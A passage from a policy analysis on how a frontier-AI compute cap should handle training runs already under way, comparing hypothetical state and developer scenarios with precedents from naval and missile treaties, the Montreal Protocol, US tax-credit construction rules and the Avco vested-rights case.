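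| Stop and seal | 10^27, from a new run | 10^27 | None unless the cap collapses |
| Continue only to the cap | 1.6×10^27, without a cooldown | 10^27 | At most 5 months |
| Cooldown for State A only | 2×10^27 | 10^27 | 7.5 months |
| Same fixed amount for both | 2.1×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 | 3.7 months |
| Same 60-day deadline for both | 3.6×10^27 | 2×10^27 | 6.4 months |
| Completion for State A only, model withheld | 4×10^27, locked away | 10^27 | None at first, then up to 15 months |
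| Case-by-case approval | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | Probably small if State C has a veto |
| Full completion for State A only | 4×10^27 | 10^27 | 15 months |
| Full completion for both | 4×10^27 | 4×10^27 | 48 days |

State C gains most from a strict stop, which wipes out State A's head start. State C therefore has good reason to want the cap soon, while State A would prefer to wait. In the discussion of the *AI 2040* critique, the scenario's author said that in real negotiations, too, the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

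If only State A may finish, the positions are reversed. In a warning about secret cheating, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Here State A would continue with State C's written consent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Beijing would pause at all while American firms held a lead. Persuading a government that is behind to let the lead grow would be harder still.

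Even a sealed checkpoint would give State A an advantage if the cap collapsed. State A could reopen its file and finish in 72 days, while State C would need at least 90 days to continue from its largest lawful checkpoint. State C might accept a disadvantage of under three weeks, but it would want to know about it before signing.

The most obvious way to offset the imbalance is a matching allowance, but negotiators would have to decide what to match. If State A gets 4×10^26 FLOP for its cooldown and State C gets the same amount above the cap, State C ends at 1.4×10^27 and is still about four months behind. To catch up, it needs 10^27 above the cap, which means a second model at twice the limit. A third country with no run under way could then demand the same. If every country gets that allowance, the cap has in effect doubled, and it would be more honest to set it at 2×10^27 from the start.

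Under shared access, State A completes its cooldown and lets State C's companies and researchers use the resulting model, without adding a second one. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would have to provide access to their models but should keep the weights private, because covert projects could exploit published weights and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

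State A could cut off shared access during a crisis. State C's ministries would also hesitate to send sensitive questions to computers on a rival's territory. Both problems would be smaller if the model ran in a data center that the two states jointly controlled.

Delaying the cap for everyone would allow more extra training than any other remedy. A 48-day delay would leave State A at 3.2×10^27 FLOP and State C at 1.6×10^27, so State A's advantage in computation would be as large as before. A 120-day delay would let both states finish their runs, but about three more large runs would start in the meantime.

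Postponing the date for State C alone would be a smaller concession. State A stops at 1.6×10^27, State C trains for another 48 days until it reaches the same total, and then either both may run an identical cooldown or neither may. But State A has to stop first and trust State C to stop later. Sealing Run A's checkpoint would help if the agreement let State A reopen it as soon as inspectors found State C training past 1.6×10^27. State A could then resume from almost the same point.

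## How earlier treaties treated unfinished ships, missile launchers and factories

State A and State C are invented, but real governments have had much the same argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the SALT I accords of 1972 limited nuclear missile launchers, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each time, at least one government had ships, launchers or factories under construction, and it was allowed to finish some of them.

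### Battleships

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to end a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed scrapping almost everything under construction. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, under his plan the United States, Britain and Japan would each keep one battleship of the newest generation. Japan would keep Nagato and scrap its sister ship, Mutsu.

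The Japanese delegation replied that Mutsu was already finished. The navy had commissioned it a few weeks earlier, and Naval Gazing adds that schoolchildren had given much of the money. Navy General Board, another naval history site, counts Mutsu among the ships still under construction when the conference opened. The two descriptions may both be fair, because a navy can commission a ship while work on it continues. A government that sets its own commissioning dates can therefore call a ship finished before the work is done. Run A's developer could do something similar by starting to sell a rough checkpoint the day before a cap takes effect.

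The two sites also disagree about whether Britain had battleships under construction. Naval Gazing says it had none. Navy General Board describes ships that were "technically under construction" because Britain had formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference. It says historians agree that these orders were bargaining chips that the Treasury did not intend to fund.

Japan kept Mutsu, and the United States and Britain wanted something comparable. The United States completed two sister ships of its newest battleship, and Britain built two entirely new ships. All three countries gave up older ships in exchange. The tonnages below come from the treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), except that the change for Japan is approximate.

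| Country | Ships it could keep, finish or build | Older ships it gave up | Change in tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu (33,800 tons) | Settsu | About +13,000 |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia (32,600 each) | Delaware and North Dakota (20,000 each) | +25,200 |
| Britain | Two new ships (up to 35,000 each) | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion (91,500 in all) | −21,500 |

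The exchange added only about 17,000 tons to the three fleets, a little over 1%. But the number of battleships with 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed, rose from two under Hughes's plan to seven. Navy General Board traces all five extra ships to Japan's determination to keep Mutsu.

In the terms of section 5, Japan got full completion and its rivals got matching allowances. Britain had no suitable hull to finish, so its allowance covered new ships, which entered service in 1927. A state that uses a matching allowance late may gain an advantage, since it can build to a newer design. If training methods improve threefold a year, State C would get about three times as much from a given number of FLOP by waiting a year.

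Giving up older ships made the exchange tolerable, but this would be hard to reproduce with AI models. Once a navy had broken up the Delaware, everyone could see that it was gone. A promise to delete an older model would reassure other countries much less, because nobody can verify the deletion.

The treaty let the United States finish Colorado and West Virginia, two of the three ships it was building in one class. Naval Gazing puts both at over 90% complete, which seems high for West Virginia, since its builders had only just launched it and took another two years to finish. The navy stopped work on the third ship, USS Washington, in February 1922, when it was about three-quarters complete, and sank it in weapons tests in November 1924. The treaty's scrapping table (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) lists USS Washington, with an age of 0, alongside the 20-year-old Maine.

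The rules made scrapping hard to reverse. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, a navy had to remove each condemned ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and either its armor or its engines. Within 18 months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. This stop-and-delete treatment suited ships well because a hull in a dockyard is hard to hide and impossible to copy.

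The treaty made one exception, allowing each country to convert two condemned ships, finished or not, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Its stated reason was to save money. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. Japan chose Akagi and Amagi, then substituted the battleship Kaga after an earthquake wrecked Amagi in 1923.

Carriers seemed a minor matter in 1922, and the treaty classed all existing ones as "experimental". In 1941 the converted carriers Akagi and Kaga were two of the six that attacked Pearl Harbor. A regulator might likewise let a developer convert a half-trained model to some apparently harmless use, such as a specialized coding model. The treaty's negotiators misjudged which kind of ship would matter most, which is a reason to be careful about allowing such conversions.

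The biggest difference between building battleships and training models is speed. The Washington Naval Conference lasted 86 days, and no battleship advanced very far in that time. Run A would have finished before the signing. Ratification took another 18 months, long enough for four consecutive 120-day runs. The United States stopped work on USS Washington two days after signing, without waiting for ratification.

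### Missile launchers

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them.

Article I of the Interim Agreement (Federation of American Scientists copy, 1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement let them complete any launcher "under active construction" on the day of signature. According to a State Department letter to President Nixon (1972), the United States had 1,054 launchers and was building none, while the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction.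 The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put the number of Soviet launchers in operation on 1 October at 1,527, so the exception probably covered around 90 launchers, all of them Soviet.

This arrangement let only one side finish everything it had under construction. The United States could accept that more easily than State C could, because the United States was ahead in other respects, notably in fitting several warheads to one missile.

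The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted stricter terms. In mid-1971 they asked for a ceiling that counted only missiles operational on 8 July or, at the latest, by the end of the year, according to Moorer's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. The heads of the army and air force went further and recommended halting all launcher construction on a fixed date.

The National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)*, from the summer of 1971, contains a compromise for the largest missiles. It would have exempted "externally completed" launchers from a freeze at the end of that year. Officials meant this to let the Soviet Union finish 12 launchers for its SS-9 missile but not a new type of silo in the same fields. They presumably chose an external test because satellites couldn't photograph the inside of a silo.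 A data center has no comparable outward sign of how close a training run is to completion, because the building and its power draw look much the same on the first day of a run as on the last.

The final rule was looser than any of these. It also set no minimum amount of completed work, so a compute cap that copied it would treat Run C, with an hour of training done, the same as Run A and let both finish.

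The agreement left 36 days between signature and the 1 July freeze, so both sides agreed to observe the terms from the day they signed, unless one of them announced that it wouldn't ratify. The agreement formally entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after signature. A 120-day training run could start and finish in that time, and at the pace of the examples, a new run would reach 1.2×10^27 FLOP in just 36 days. A compute cap would therefore need a standstill from signature even more than SALT I did.

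According to the State Department's letter, the rule also barred both sides from resuming construction they had already suspended. This was reasonable for silos, because it stopped either country from keeping abandoned excavations as a reserve, but it would be a mistake to copy it for training runs. A developer that had paused a run for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning in 2026, would lose the right to finish it, while a competitor that had kept going would not. Developers who expected a cap would then be reluctant to pause any run.

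### Submarines, and the number 740

The agreement froze submarine launchers at the number "operational and under construction" on the day of signature. The Soviet Union could add launchers above that baseline only by retiring older ones, up to a ceiling of 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines. The United States had a baseline of 656 and a ceiling of 710 on 44 submarines. A higher baseline would let the Soviet Union build more new submarines before it had to retire any old launchers, so the two governments argued hard about how many submarines it was building.

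The Soviet side claimed 48 modern submarines. Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, rejected that figure and put the number at 41 to 43. He also needed to show Congress that the Soviet Union would retire some old submarines. The two sides were still arguing in Moscow the day before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the Soviet negotiator Leonid Smirnov multiplying 48 submarines by 16 tubes to get 768 launchers, and Kissinger replying that the difficulty was political.

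The Americans had proposed 740 launchers. Their chief negotiator explained the figure in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972). The CIA estimated that the modern Soviet submarines had 608 to 652 launchers, finished or under construction. Adding about 100 on two older classes gave a range of 708 to 752. Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the top of that range. It also fitted the ceiling of 950, because the Soviet Union had 209 old land-based missiles to trade in, and subtracting those leaves 741.

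Smirnov then accepted 740 launchers, but only counting those on nuclear-powered submarines. Smith's total had also included about 70 launchers on old diesel boats. The table compares the figures, and its second row subtracts those 70 from Smith's total.

| What the figure covers | Soviet launchers |
|---|---|
| American estimate, modern submarines only | 608–652 |
| American estimate, all nuclear-powered submarines | 638–682 |
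| American estimate, with diesel submarines | 708–752 |
| Soviet claim, modern submarines only | 768 |
| Agreed baseline, all nuclear-powered submarines | 740 |

By the Americans' own estimate, the baseline was therefore 58 to 102 launchers too high, enough for the Soviet Union to build roughly four to six submarines without retiring anything. But Kissinger got a promise that modern missiles placed on the diesel boats would count towards the limit of 950.

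The CIA counted 516 submarine launchers in operation on 1 October 1972, so at least 224 of the 740 in the baseline were still under construction or didn't exist.

The two sides never agreed on what "under construction" meant. The American definition covered submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. In an earlier message, Smith reported that the Soviet delegation accepted the American definition of "operational" but not this one, and had offered no alternative. His delegation suspected that the Soviets wanted to stay flexible on the term while they negotiated the numbers.

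Agreeing on a number allowed the Americans and Soviets to sign without a definition. Two governments negotiating a compute cap could likewise list the runs each may finish, with a FLOP total for each run, instead of arguing about when a run begins. But they would also risk repeating the overstatement. The Americans could compare the Soviet claim of 48 with satellite photographs of Soviet shipyards. A government would find it harder to check a rival's claim that it has three large runs under way, unless inspectors had access to the data centers.

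### Disputes after SALT I

The best-documented complaints appear in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Heritage was deeply skeptical of Soviet intentions, but the paper quotes at length from a government report that gave a less alarming assessment.

In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields. They were cylindrical, with blow-away doors and the kind of suspension used for launchers. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviet Union said they were launch-control centers. The United States dropped the matter only in early 1977, after concluding that they were then being used as control centers. Telling an exempt training run from a forbidden one in the same data center would be even harder.

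Under the replacement rule, the Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 old launchers by 1976 to make room for new submarines, but it was late with 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States raised it, and agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. That remedy worked because sea trials are easy to observe. Heritage also reported that the Soviet Union had 64 modern submarines, over the limit of 62. The American government answered that the extra boats had not begun sea trials and so did not yet count.

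The dispute over missile size is the most useful one for compute caps. The agreement limited the number of silos and barred either country from converting a silo for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, but the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy. They did agree that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10–15%, but a silo that is 15% deeper and 15% wider has 52% more volume. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic meters, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The American government raised the matter and concluded that the replacement was not a violation.

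A cap that let each country finish a certain number of runs would have the same weakness, because developers could enlarge the runs. If Run A's developer increased both the parameters and the training tokens by 15%, the run would use 32% more computation, or 5.3×10^27 FLOP instead of 4×10^27. An allowance should therefore limit total FLOP instead of the number of runs.

### Two half-built missile defense sites

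The SALT I treaty on missile defenses allowed each country only one site to protect missile silos. The United States was building two, one in North Dakota and another near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to the State Department's letter, the North Dakota site could go ahead, but the treaty ruled out completing the one in Montana.

On the day of the signing, according to a U.S. Army history, the defense secretary ordered work in Montana to stop. Construction ended the next day, leaving thousands of workers without jobs in the small town of Conrad, where railroad cars full of equipment stood idle. Two years later the Corps of Engineers had restored the land for farming.

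The North Dakota site was about 80% complete, and the army finished it. It became fully operational in October 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. Stopping construction in Montana was abrupt and painful for the town of Conrad, but it worked, and the United States probably gained little from finishing the North Dakota site.

### Factories

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. The protocol set each country's limits as percentages of what it had produced and consumed in 1986. That baseline would have left out the future output of any factory still under construction.

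Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol* let such a country add that output to its 1986 production figure, on several conditions:

- The country could not be one of the developing countries covered by Article 5, which had a slower timetable of their own.
- It must have been building the factory, or have signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987.
- Its national legislation must have provided for the factory before 1 January 1987.
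- It had to complete the factory by 31 December 1990.
- The extra production could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

The country also had to notify the protocol's secretariat of any production it added.

These conditions fit the Soviet Union, which had asked for the clause, although no country is named. The Soviet five-year plan for 1986–1990 had the force of law and provided for new CFC plants, which accounts for the condition about legislation. The deadline was the last day of the plan.

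It is less clear how much production the Soviet Union added. With about 285 million people, the country could consume roughly 140,000 tonnes a year under the per-person limit. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so this limit did not directly restrict what the new factories made for export.

The privilege was also temporary. The added production became part of the baseline, so it shrank with every later cut. Governments soon tightened the timetable and agreed that industrialized countries would stop making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. A factory completed on the last permitted day could expect about five years of lawful production. (Russia in fact carried on until 2000, in breach of the timetable.)

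Of the three treaties, this one comes closest to a completion allowance. It combines an early cutoff date, a completion deadline and a limit on quantity. The cutoff for legislation fell more than eight months before the protocol's adoption, so a government couldn't qualify by rushing to authorize a factory during the last round of talks.

Some of the conditions would need changing for training runs. A signed contract was enough to qualify, even if construction had not begun. Applied to training, that rule would protect a developer that had only reserved its chips and could still redesign the run to fit the cap. The requirement for prior legislation worked because Soviet law was public and hard to backdate. A company's nearest equivalent is a board-approved budget, which is private and easier to alter.

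A deadline more than three years away was reasonable for a chemical plant. An AI developer could complete nine 120-day training runs in that time, so a compute cap would have to rely mainly on the limit on quantity rather than the deadline.

A CFC factory adds to the damage each year it operates, so governments can limit the harm by cutting its output later. A model, however, has all its capabilities once training ends. Governments could still restrict its use, but they could not phase it down as they did CFC production.

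When governments later added a second list of chemicals to the protocol, they extended the clause to the new chemicals but left its dates unchanged. A factory begun in 1989 therefore could not qualify, even if it made a chemical that was unregulated at the time. If regulators keep lowering a compute cap, they will have to decide each time whether to keep the original cutoff date. Keeping it would discourage developers from starting large runs before each reduction, but it would be hard on those who had lawfully begun a run with no warning that the cap would be lowered.

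### What decided which projects survived

None of these treaties set a percentage of completion that entitled a project to continue. The projects furthest along tended to be allowed to continue, including Colorado, West Virginia and the North Dakota site. But USS Washington was abandoned when three-quarters built, while Britain was allowed to build two ships it had not begun. In 1971 the United States considered a completion test for the largest Soviet silos, but the final agreement allowed any that were under active construction.

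Bargaining explains the results better. Japan would probably have refused to sign without Mutsu, and the Soviet Union had silos under construction when the United States had none. Governments also had to give their rivals something in return, or already hold an advantage elsewhere. This fits the bargaining between State A and State C in section 5.

Three signed treaties are a biased sample, however. Negotiations that failed because a country refused an exception, or insisted on one, left no treaty to examine. The cases show that an agreement can survive exceptions for unfinished projects, but they don't show how often such exceptions are necessary.

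## Compute already spent as the test for permission to finish

A legislature has to treat many developers alike, so it can't bargain over each unfinished project as three naval powers or two nuclear powers can. It needs a qualifying test written in advance. The obvious candidate is a spent-compute test, which lets a run finish if it had already used enough computation by the cutoff date.

### Ways to write the test

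Let U be the FLOP a run has used by the cutoff date and P its planned compute. A drafter could choose between these tests or combine them:

- **Absolute test:** U ≥ X, where X is a fixed amount such as 5×10^26 FLOP.
- **Share test:** U/P ≥ s, where s is a percentage such as 25%.
- **Money test:** M/K ≥ m, where M is what the developer has spent on the run or must pay under contract, K is the run's expected total cost, and m is a percentage.
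- **Combined test:** the run must pass two or more tests, for example 10^26 FLOP and 10% of its planned compute.

The table applies these tests to the four example runs. It assumes that the cutoff date is also the cap date, that Run D's two stages count as one run, and that every developer has rented its chips for the whole run under a contract it can't cancel.

| Test | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
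|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP used | Passes | Just passes | Fails | Passes |
| 5% of planned compute | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 25% of planned compute | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 50% of planned compute | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 5% of cost, spent or under contract | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 10^26 FLOP and 10% of planned compute | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

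For runs the size of A, B and C, the first 5% of training takes six days and $280 million of chip time. Reaching 25% takes 30 days and $1.4 billion, and reaching 50% takes 60 days and $2.8 billion. At 50%, a run has already used twice the compute the cap allows. Among runs this large, a strict share test therefore favors those furthest over the cap, even though the law is meant to keep models small.

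Run A has used far more computation than Run D and cost about $900 million more, yet it fails the 50% test and Run D passes. Under an absolute test set at 10^27 FLOP, Run A would pass and Run D would fail. The drafter has to decide whether a large investment or a nearly finished run deserves more protection.

The cutoff date matters as much as the percentage. If the cutoff fell 30 days before the cap date, Run A would have been on day 18 with 15% of its planned compute used, so it would fail the 25% test. Run B would not have started.

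### How developers could game each test

If the test is a fixed amount of compute, a developer can pass it sooner by using more chips, so the test favors large companies even if nobody cheats. A developer could also inflate its total by training on needlessly large batches, which use more operations for the same progress.

A developer can pass a share test by declaring a smaller plan than it intends to carry out. Run B has used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 12.5% of its planned 4×10^27. If its developer declares a plan of 2×10^27 instead, the share rises to 25%. The developer loses nothing by doing this if it can extend the run later, so the declared plan must also be the most the run may ever use. Run B's developer would then have to give up half the run to pass. Understating the plan wouldn't help Run C, whose share would be only 0.14% even if its declared plan barely exceeded the cap.

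Money tests are the easiest to game. One hour into Run C, its developer owes $5.6 billion for chips and so passes at any percentage. A developer that owns its chips might fail on the same day with the same amount of training done. Companies could also sign contracts that look more binding than they are. The US tax rules discussed below treat a contract as binding even if it limits damages to 5% of the price. If a compute cap borrowed that definition, Run C's developer could qualify with a contract it could abandon for $280 million.

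Any fixed threshold also makes a small difference in compute decisive. Under a 25% test, a run that is an hour short of the threshold on the cutoff date would not be allowed to finish. One more hour, at a cost of $1.9 million, would let it use another 3×10^27 FLOP, or $4.2 billion worth of chip time. Developers near the threshold would have a strong incentive to cross it, and regulators would have to defend their measurements to within a fraction of a percent. The European Commission's 30% margin of error would be far too wide for this.

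A sliding scale would remove the cliff. No published draft contains one, but a simple version would multiply the share of the plan already completed by the planned FLOP that the cap would otherwise forbid:

allowance = (U/P) × planned FLOP beyond the cap, or beyond U if the run has already passed the cap

| Run | Share completed | Planned FLOP the cap would forbid | Allowance | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
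| A | 40% | 2.4×10^27 | 9.6×10^26 | 2.56×10^27 |
| B | 12.5% | 3×10^27 | 3.75×10^26 | 1.375×10^27 |
| C | 0.035% | 3×10^27 | 10^24 | Just over 10^27 |
| D | 60% | 5×10^26 | 3×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 |

Run C would get about 45 minutes of extra training. Understating the plan would reduce a run's allowance. Declaring 2×10^27, for example, would cut Run B's to 2.5×10^26. Overstating the plan would raise the allowance, but never above the amount of compute the run had already used. The main drawback is that most developers would get part of what they wanted, and a regulator would have to check a plan and a total for each one, however small the claim.

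### Why past spending should count

Run A's developer has spent $2.2 billion that it cannot recover, whatever the regulator decides. Economists call this a sunk cost, and the standard advice is to ignore it. Finishing the model would cost another $3.4 billion. That remaining cost, and the benefits and dangers of the finished model, would be the same if the first 40% of the training had been free.

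This objection needs one refinement, because past training has made the model cheaper to complete. If the finished model's benefits, minus its expected harm, are worth V, then a new run of this size is worthwhile when V exceeds $5.6 billion, and finishing Run A is worthwhile when V exceeds $3.4 billion. The computation already done changes the answer only if V lies between those two figures. A legislature that caps training has presumably concluded that V is much lower, and probably negative, for models above the cap. The $2.2 billion saving is also small next to the harm such a law is meant to prevent. A 0.22% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion would cancel it out.

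The reliance argument is about fairness. Run A's developer broke no law when it started training. If the public wants a cap for everyone's safety, it seems wrong for one company to bear most of the cost because its run happened to be at day 48. A more practical version of the argument is that companies invest less, or demand higher returns, when governments wipe out lawful investments without warning. That matters less here, since a cap is supposed to discourage very large runs. But investors might also become wary of data centers and smaller models that the government does not want to discourage.

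A developer's claim of reliance is weaker if it saw the rule coming. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were proposing limits on frontier training. A company that started a $5.6 billion run after that can hardly say that a cap was unthinkable, although it could reasonably doubt that one would arrive within 120 days.

Spent compute is also evidence of whether a company meant to train a model. A company that has used 10^26 FLOP on a run almost certainly did, whereas one that has used 10^24 may have started the run only to get permission to continue under the cap. This is a good reason to require some past computation before a run can qualify, but it doesn't justify giving a larger allowance to whoever has used the most.

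### Paying the developer instead

If the complaint is that a company has lost money it invested lawfully, a payment can remedy the loss. Paying Run A's developer $2.2 billion would cover its chip costs without producing a more powerful model. Letting the run finish would also compensate the developer, but everyone else would bear the added risk.

The right amount of compensation is debatable. The developer might ask for the profits it expected from the finished model, but every company loses such profits under a cap, including those that had only planned a run. A narrower measure is the cost of putting the developer in the same position as its rivals. A new run at the cap of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion and take 30 days, so $1.4 billion might be fair compensation for Run A. The developers of Runs B and D could claim much less, since each can still release a usable model under the cap.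 Run C's developer could claim $1.9 million at most.

A government that pays a developer for a run should also take control of the checkpoint or have it sealed. Otherwise the developer would have both the money and a head start if the cap were later lifted.

Compensating developers has a big practical advantage over letting them finish their runs. Lawyers can argue about the amount for years while the training stays stopped, whereas a dispute about permission to finish has to end quickly.

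There are serious objections to compensating developers for interrupted runs. Voters may not like sending billions to some of the world's richest companies. A promise to refund any interrupted run would also encourage developers to start risky ones, so payment should exclude runs that began after the government announced the cap. And compensation doesn't solve the bargaining problem between states, since a government that refuses to give up its lead is unlikely to do so for $1.4 billion.

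### Wind and solar farms, and the 5% test

American energy law has more experience with this kind of test than any other field. Congress sometimes sets an end date for clean energy tax credits. It used to require developers to finish projects by that date, but large projects take years and developers couldn't be sure of finishing in time, so Congress switched to deadlines for beginning construction.

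From 2013 the US Internal Revenue Service recognized two ways for a developer to begin a project: starting "physical work of a significant nature", or paying or incurring at least 5% of the project's total cost. Either way, the developer then had to keep making progress towards completion. The 2013 notice measured the 5% against the project's final cost to deal with understated budgets, so a project that overran could lose its status afterwards. A test based on the share of a training run's compute already used could likewise measure that share against the run's final total.

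In July 2025 Congress shortened the tax credits for wind and solar. Projects had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be operating by the end of 2027. Three days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". The IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025) then removed the 5% test for all wind projects and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts, leaving physical work as the only way for them to show that construction had begun.

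The IRS said it wanted to stop developers from getting round the deadline and to ensure that they had built a substantial portion of each project by then. Government lawyers later explained that the worry was stockpiling. A developer could buy equipment worth 5% of a project's cost, store it, and decide later where to build. An AI company could do the equivalent by prepaying for computing time and choosing later which model to train.

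It is hard to see how the notice would have ensured that a substantial portion was built. Under the physical-work test, the IRS looked at the nature of the work and set no minimum amount, cost or percentage. Digging a wind turbine's foundation counted, as did having certain components custom-made under a binding contract. Planning, financing, permits, site clearing and parts from a manufacturer's ordinary stock did not count. The law firm McGuireWoods' *IRS Notice 2025-42 Leaves Beginning of Construction Guidance for Wind and Solar* advised that starting work on one main power transformer should still be enough. For some projects, the remaining test was probably cheaper to pass than the 5% test.

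The closest thing to physical work in a training run is the first weight update of the full-size model, which costs about $700. Under a compute cap that copied the physical-work test, prepaid contracts and prepared datasets would not qualify a run for permission to finish, but Run C would still qualify.

The test's vagueness has also caused trouble. *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) reports that developers rushed to qualify and secured subsidies for enough solar projects to nearly double the country's current capacity. Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush* reports that investors and buyers are now questioning whether the work qualifies. A FLOP count is easier to check than whether digging at a site counts as significant work.

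The IRS's rules on continuity would be worth copying. The IRS excused delays beyond a developer's control, such as severe weather, supply shortages and written government requests concerning public safety. It also treated progress as continuous if the project was operating within four calendar years after the year construction began. Four years would be far too long for a training run, but the list of excuses would protect a company that paused a run for safety reasons, whereas the SALT I rule on suspended silos would not.

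Under the notice, a partly developed project also keeps its status if the developer sells it. If the developer sells only loose equipment to an unrelated company, the buyer can't count the seller's earlier work. In the notice's example, the equipment cost $60,000 and went into a project worth $1 million, so it would have been 6% of the total. A cap needs a similar rule for checkpoints. Otherwise Run C's developer could buy another company's 40%-trained model the day before the cutoff date and pass a 25% test.

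### The court case

A group of environmental organizations, public bodies and energy companies sued in December 2025. One of them, the Hopi Utilities Corporation, had already spent 5% of the expected cost of an 8-megawatt solar project, which would have qualified without the notice. The corporation was instead paying for faster approvals and extra legal work so that it could start construction in time.

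The plaintiffs won on 6 June 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026) that the notice was arbitrary. The IRS had repeatedly confirmed the 5% test for more than a decade, and developers had planned around it. The agency hadn't explained how a project that met the test was evading the deadline, why wind and large solar projects needed different treatment from other technologies, or why it rejected milder remedies such as audits and reporting requirements. The judge doubted that stockpiling was the real reason for the change. Her order (Kollar-Kotelly, 2026) struck down the whole notice and sent the matter back to the IRS.

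In ruling for the plaintiffs, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held only that an agency must take serious reliance into account and give proper reasons before it changes course. It did not hold that developers who had spent 5% were entitled to the credit whatever the government did. The court dismissed the Hopi company from the case because it could have sued for a tax refund instead.

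The ruling also came less than four weeks before the deadline, and a tax lawyer quoted in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) expected it to change little. In July, Hall and Krouglov (2026) wrote in *Wind and Solar Safe Harbor Survives Court Ruling* that the 5% test was back in effect but that they expected an appeal. The case took about six months even though the judge had sped it up, so developers of unfinished runs can't rely on the courts to settle in time what a qualifying test means.

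A more basic difference lies in the consequences of the regulator's decision. A wind farm that misses the deadline loses a subsidy, but its owner may still build it. If the regulator wrongly lets it qualify, the Treasury loses some revenue. Wrongly letting a training run continue could put a dangerous model into the world, so the evidence for allowing it should be stronger.

### Avco and vested rights

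In the Avco case, the state forbade the developer to proceed without new permission, which is closer to what a compute cap would do. Avco Community Developers owned a 74-acre tract near the coast in Orange County, California, as part of a larger estate. The county had zoned the tract for housing and approved a plan dividing it into lots. Avco graded the land and began putting in roads, storm drains and utilities. From 1 February 1973, a new state law required a permit from a coastal commission for any development in the area.

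By that date Avco had spent $2,082,070 on the tract and owed another $740,468. It said the delay was costing it more than $7,000 a day. But it had no building permit, partly because the county wouldn't issue one until the grading was complete. The trial judge thought fairness favored Avco but ruled against it.

In *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com* (Mosk, 1976), California's supreme court unanimously held that Avco had no right to build. The court explained that a landowner gets a vested right to finish after doing substantial work and taking on substantial liabilities in good faith reliance on a government permit. Avco had done the work, but the county had never approved any particular building and didn't know how tall the buildings would be. Because the right comes from the government's promise, a landowner can't gain it by spending money alone.

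Mosk also worried about how long an exemption could last. If building roads and drains were enough to qualify, land divided into lots decades earlier could escape every later zoning law. A completion allowance with no end date would have the same problem, since a company could keep an old checkpoint for years and then claim the right to finish training it.

The opinion draws on an earlier case in which a company called Spindler had spent over $300,000 preparing a site for apartments before the city rezoned it. Spindler had a right to finish the grading that its permit covered, but not to build the apartments. It had taken "a calculated risk" by continuing once it knew that the city was considering a change. The same reasoning might protect Run D's pretraining if a regulator had approved it, but not the reinforcement learning planned afterwards.

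Builders with permits did better. The coastal law originally protected anyone who had a building permit and had diligently begun work in good faith before 1 April 1972, ten months before the permit requirement took effect. In a 1973 case about a company called See The Sea, the Supreme Court of California extended this protection to builders with permits who had started later, but only if they had done substantial work by 1 February 1973.

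No government issues permits for large training runs, so Run A's developer relied only on the absence of a law against them. Under Avco, that would probably give it no right to finish. A developer whose run inspectors had approved in writing, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would require for medium-sized runs, would have a much stronger claim if the cap were later lowered. A regulator that wants to stay free to apply a lower cap to approved runs should state in every approval whether the approval still applies after the cap changes. California did something similar in 1979, when it let cities sign agreements with builders that fix the rules for a particular project in advance.

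### Contracts under the Clean Air Act

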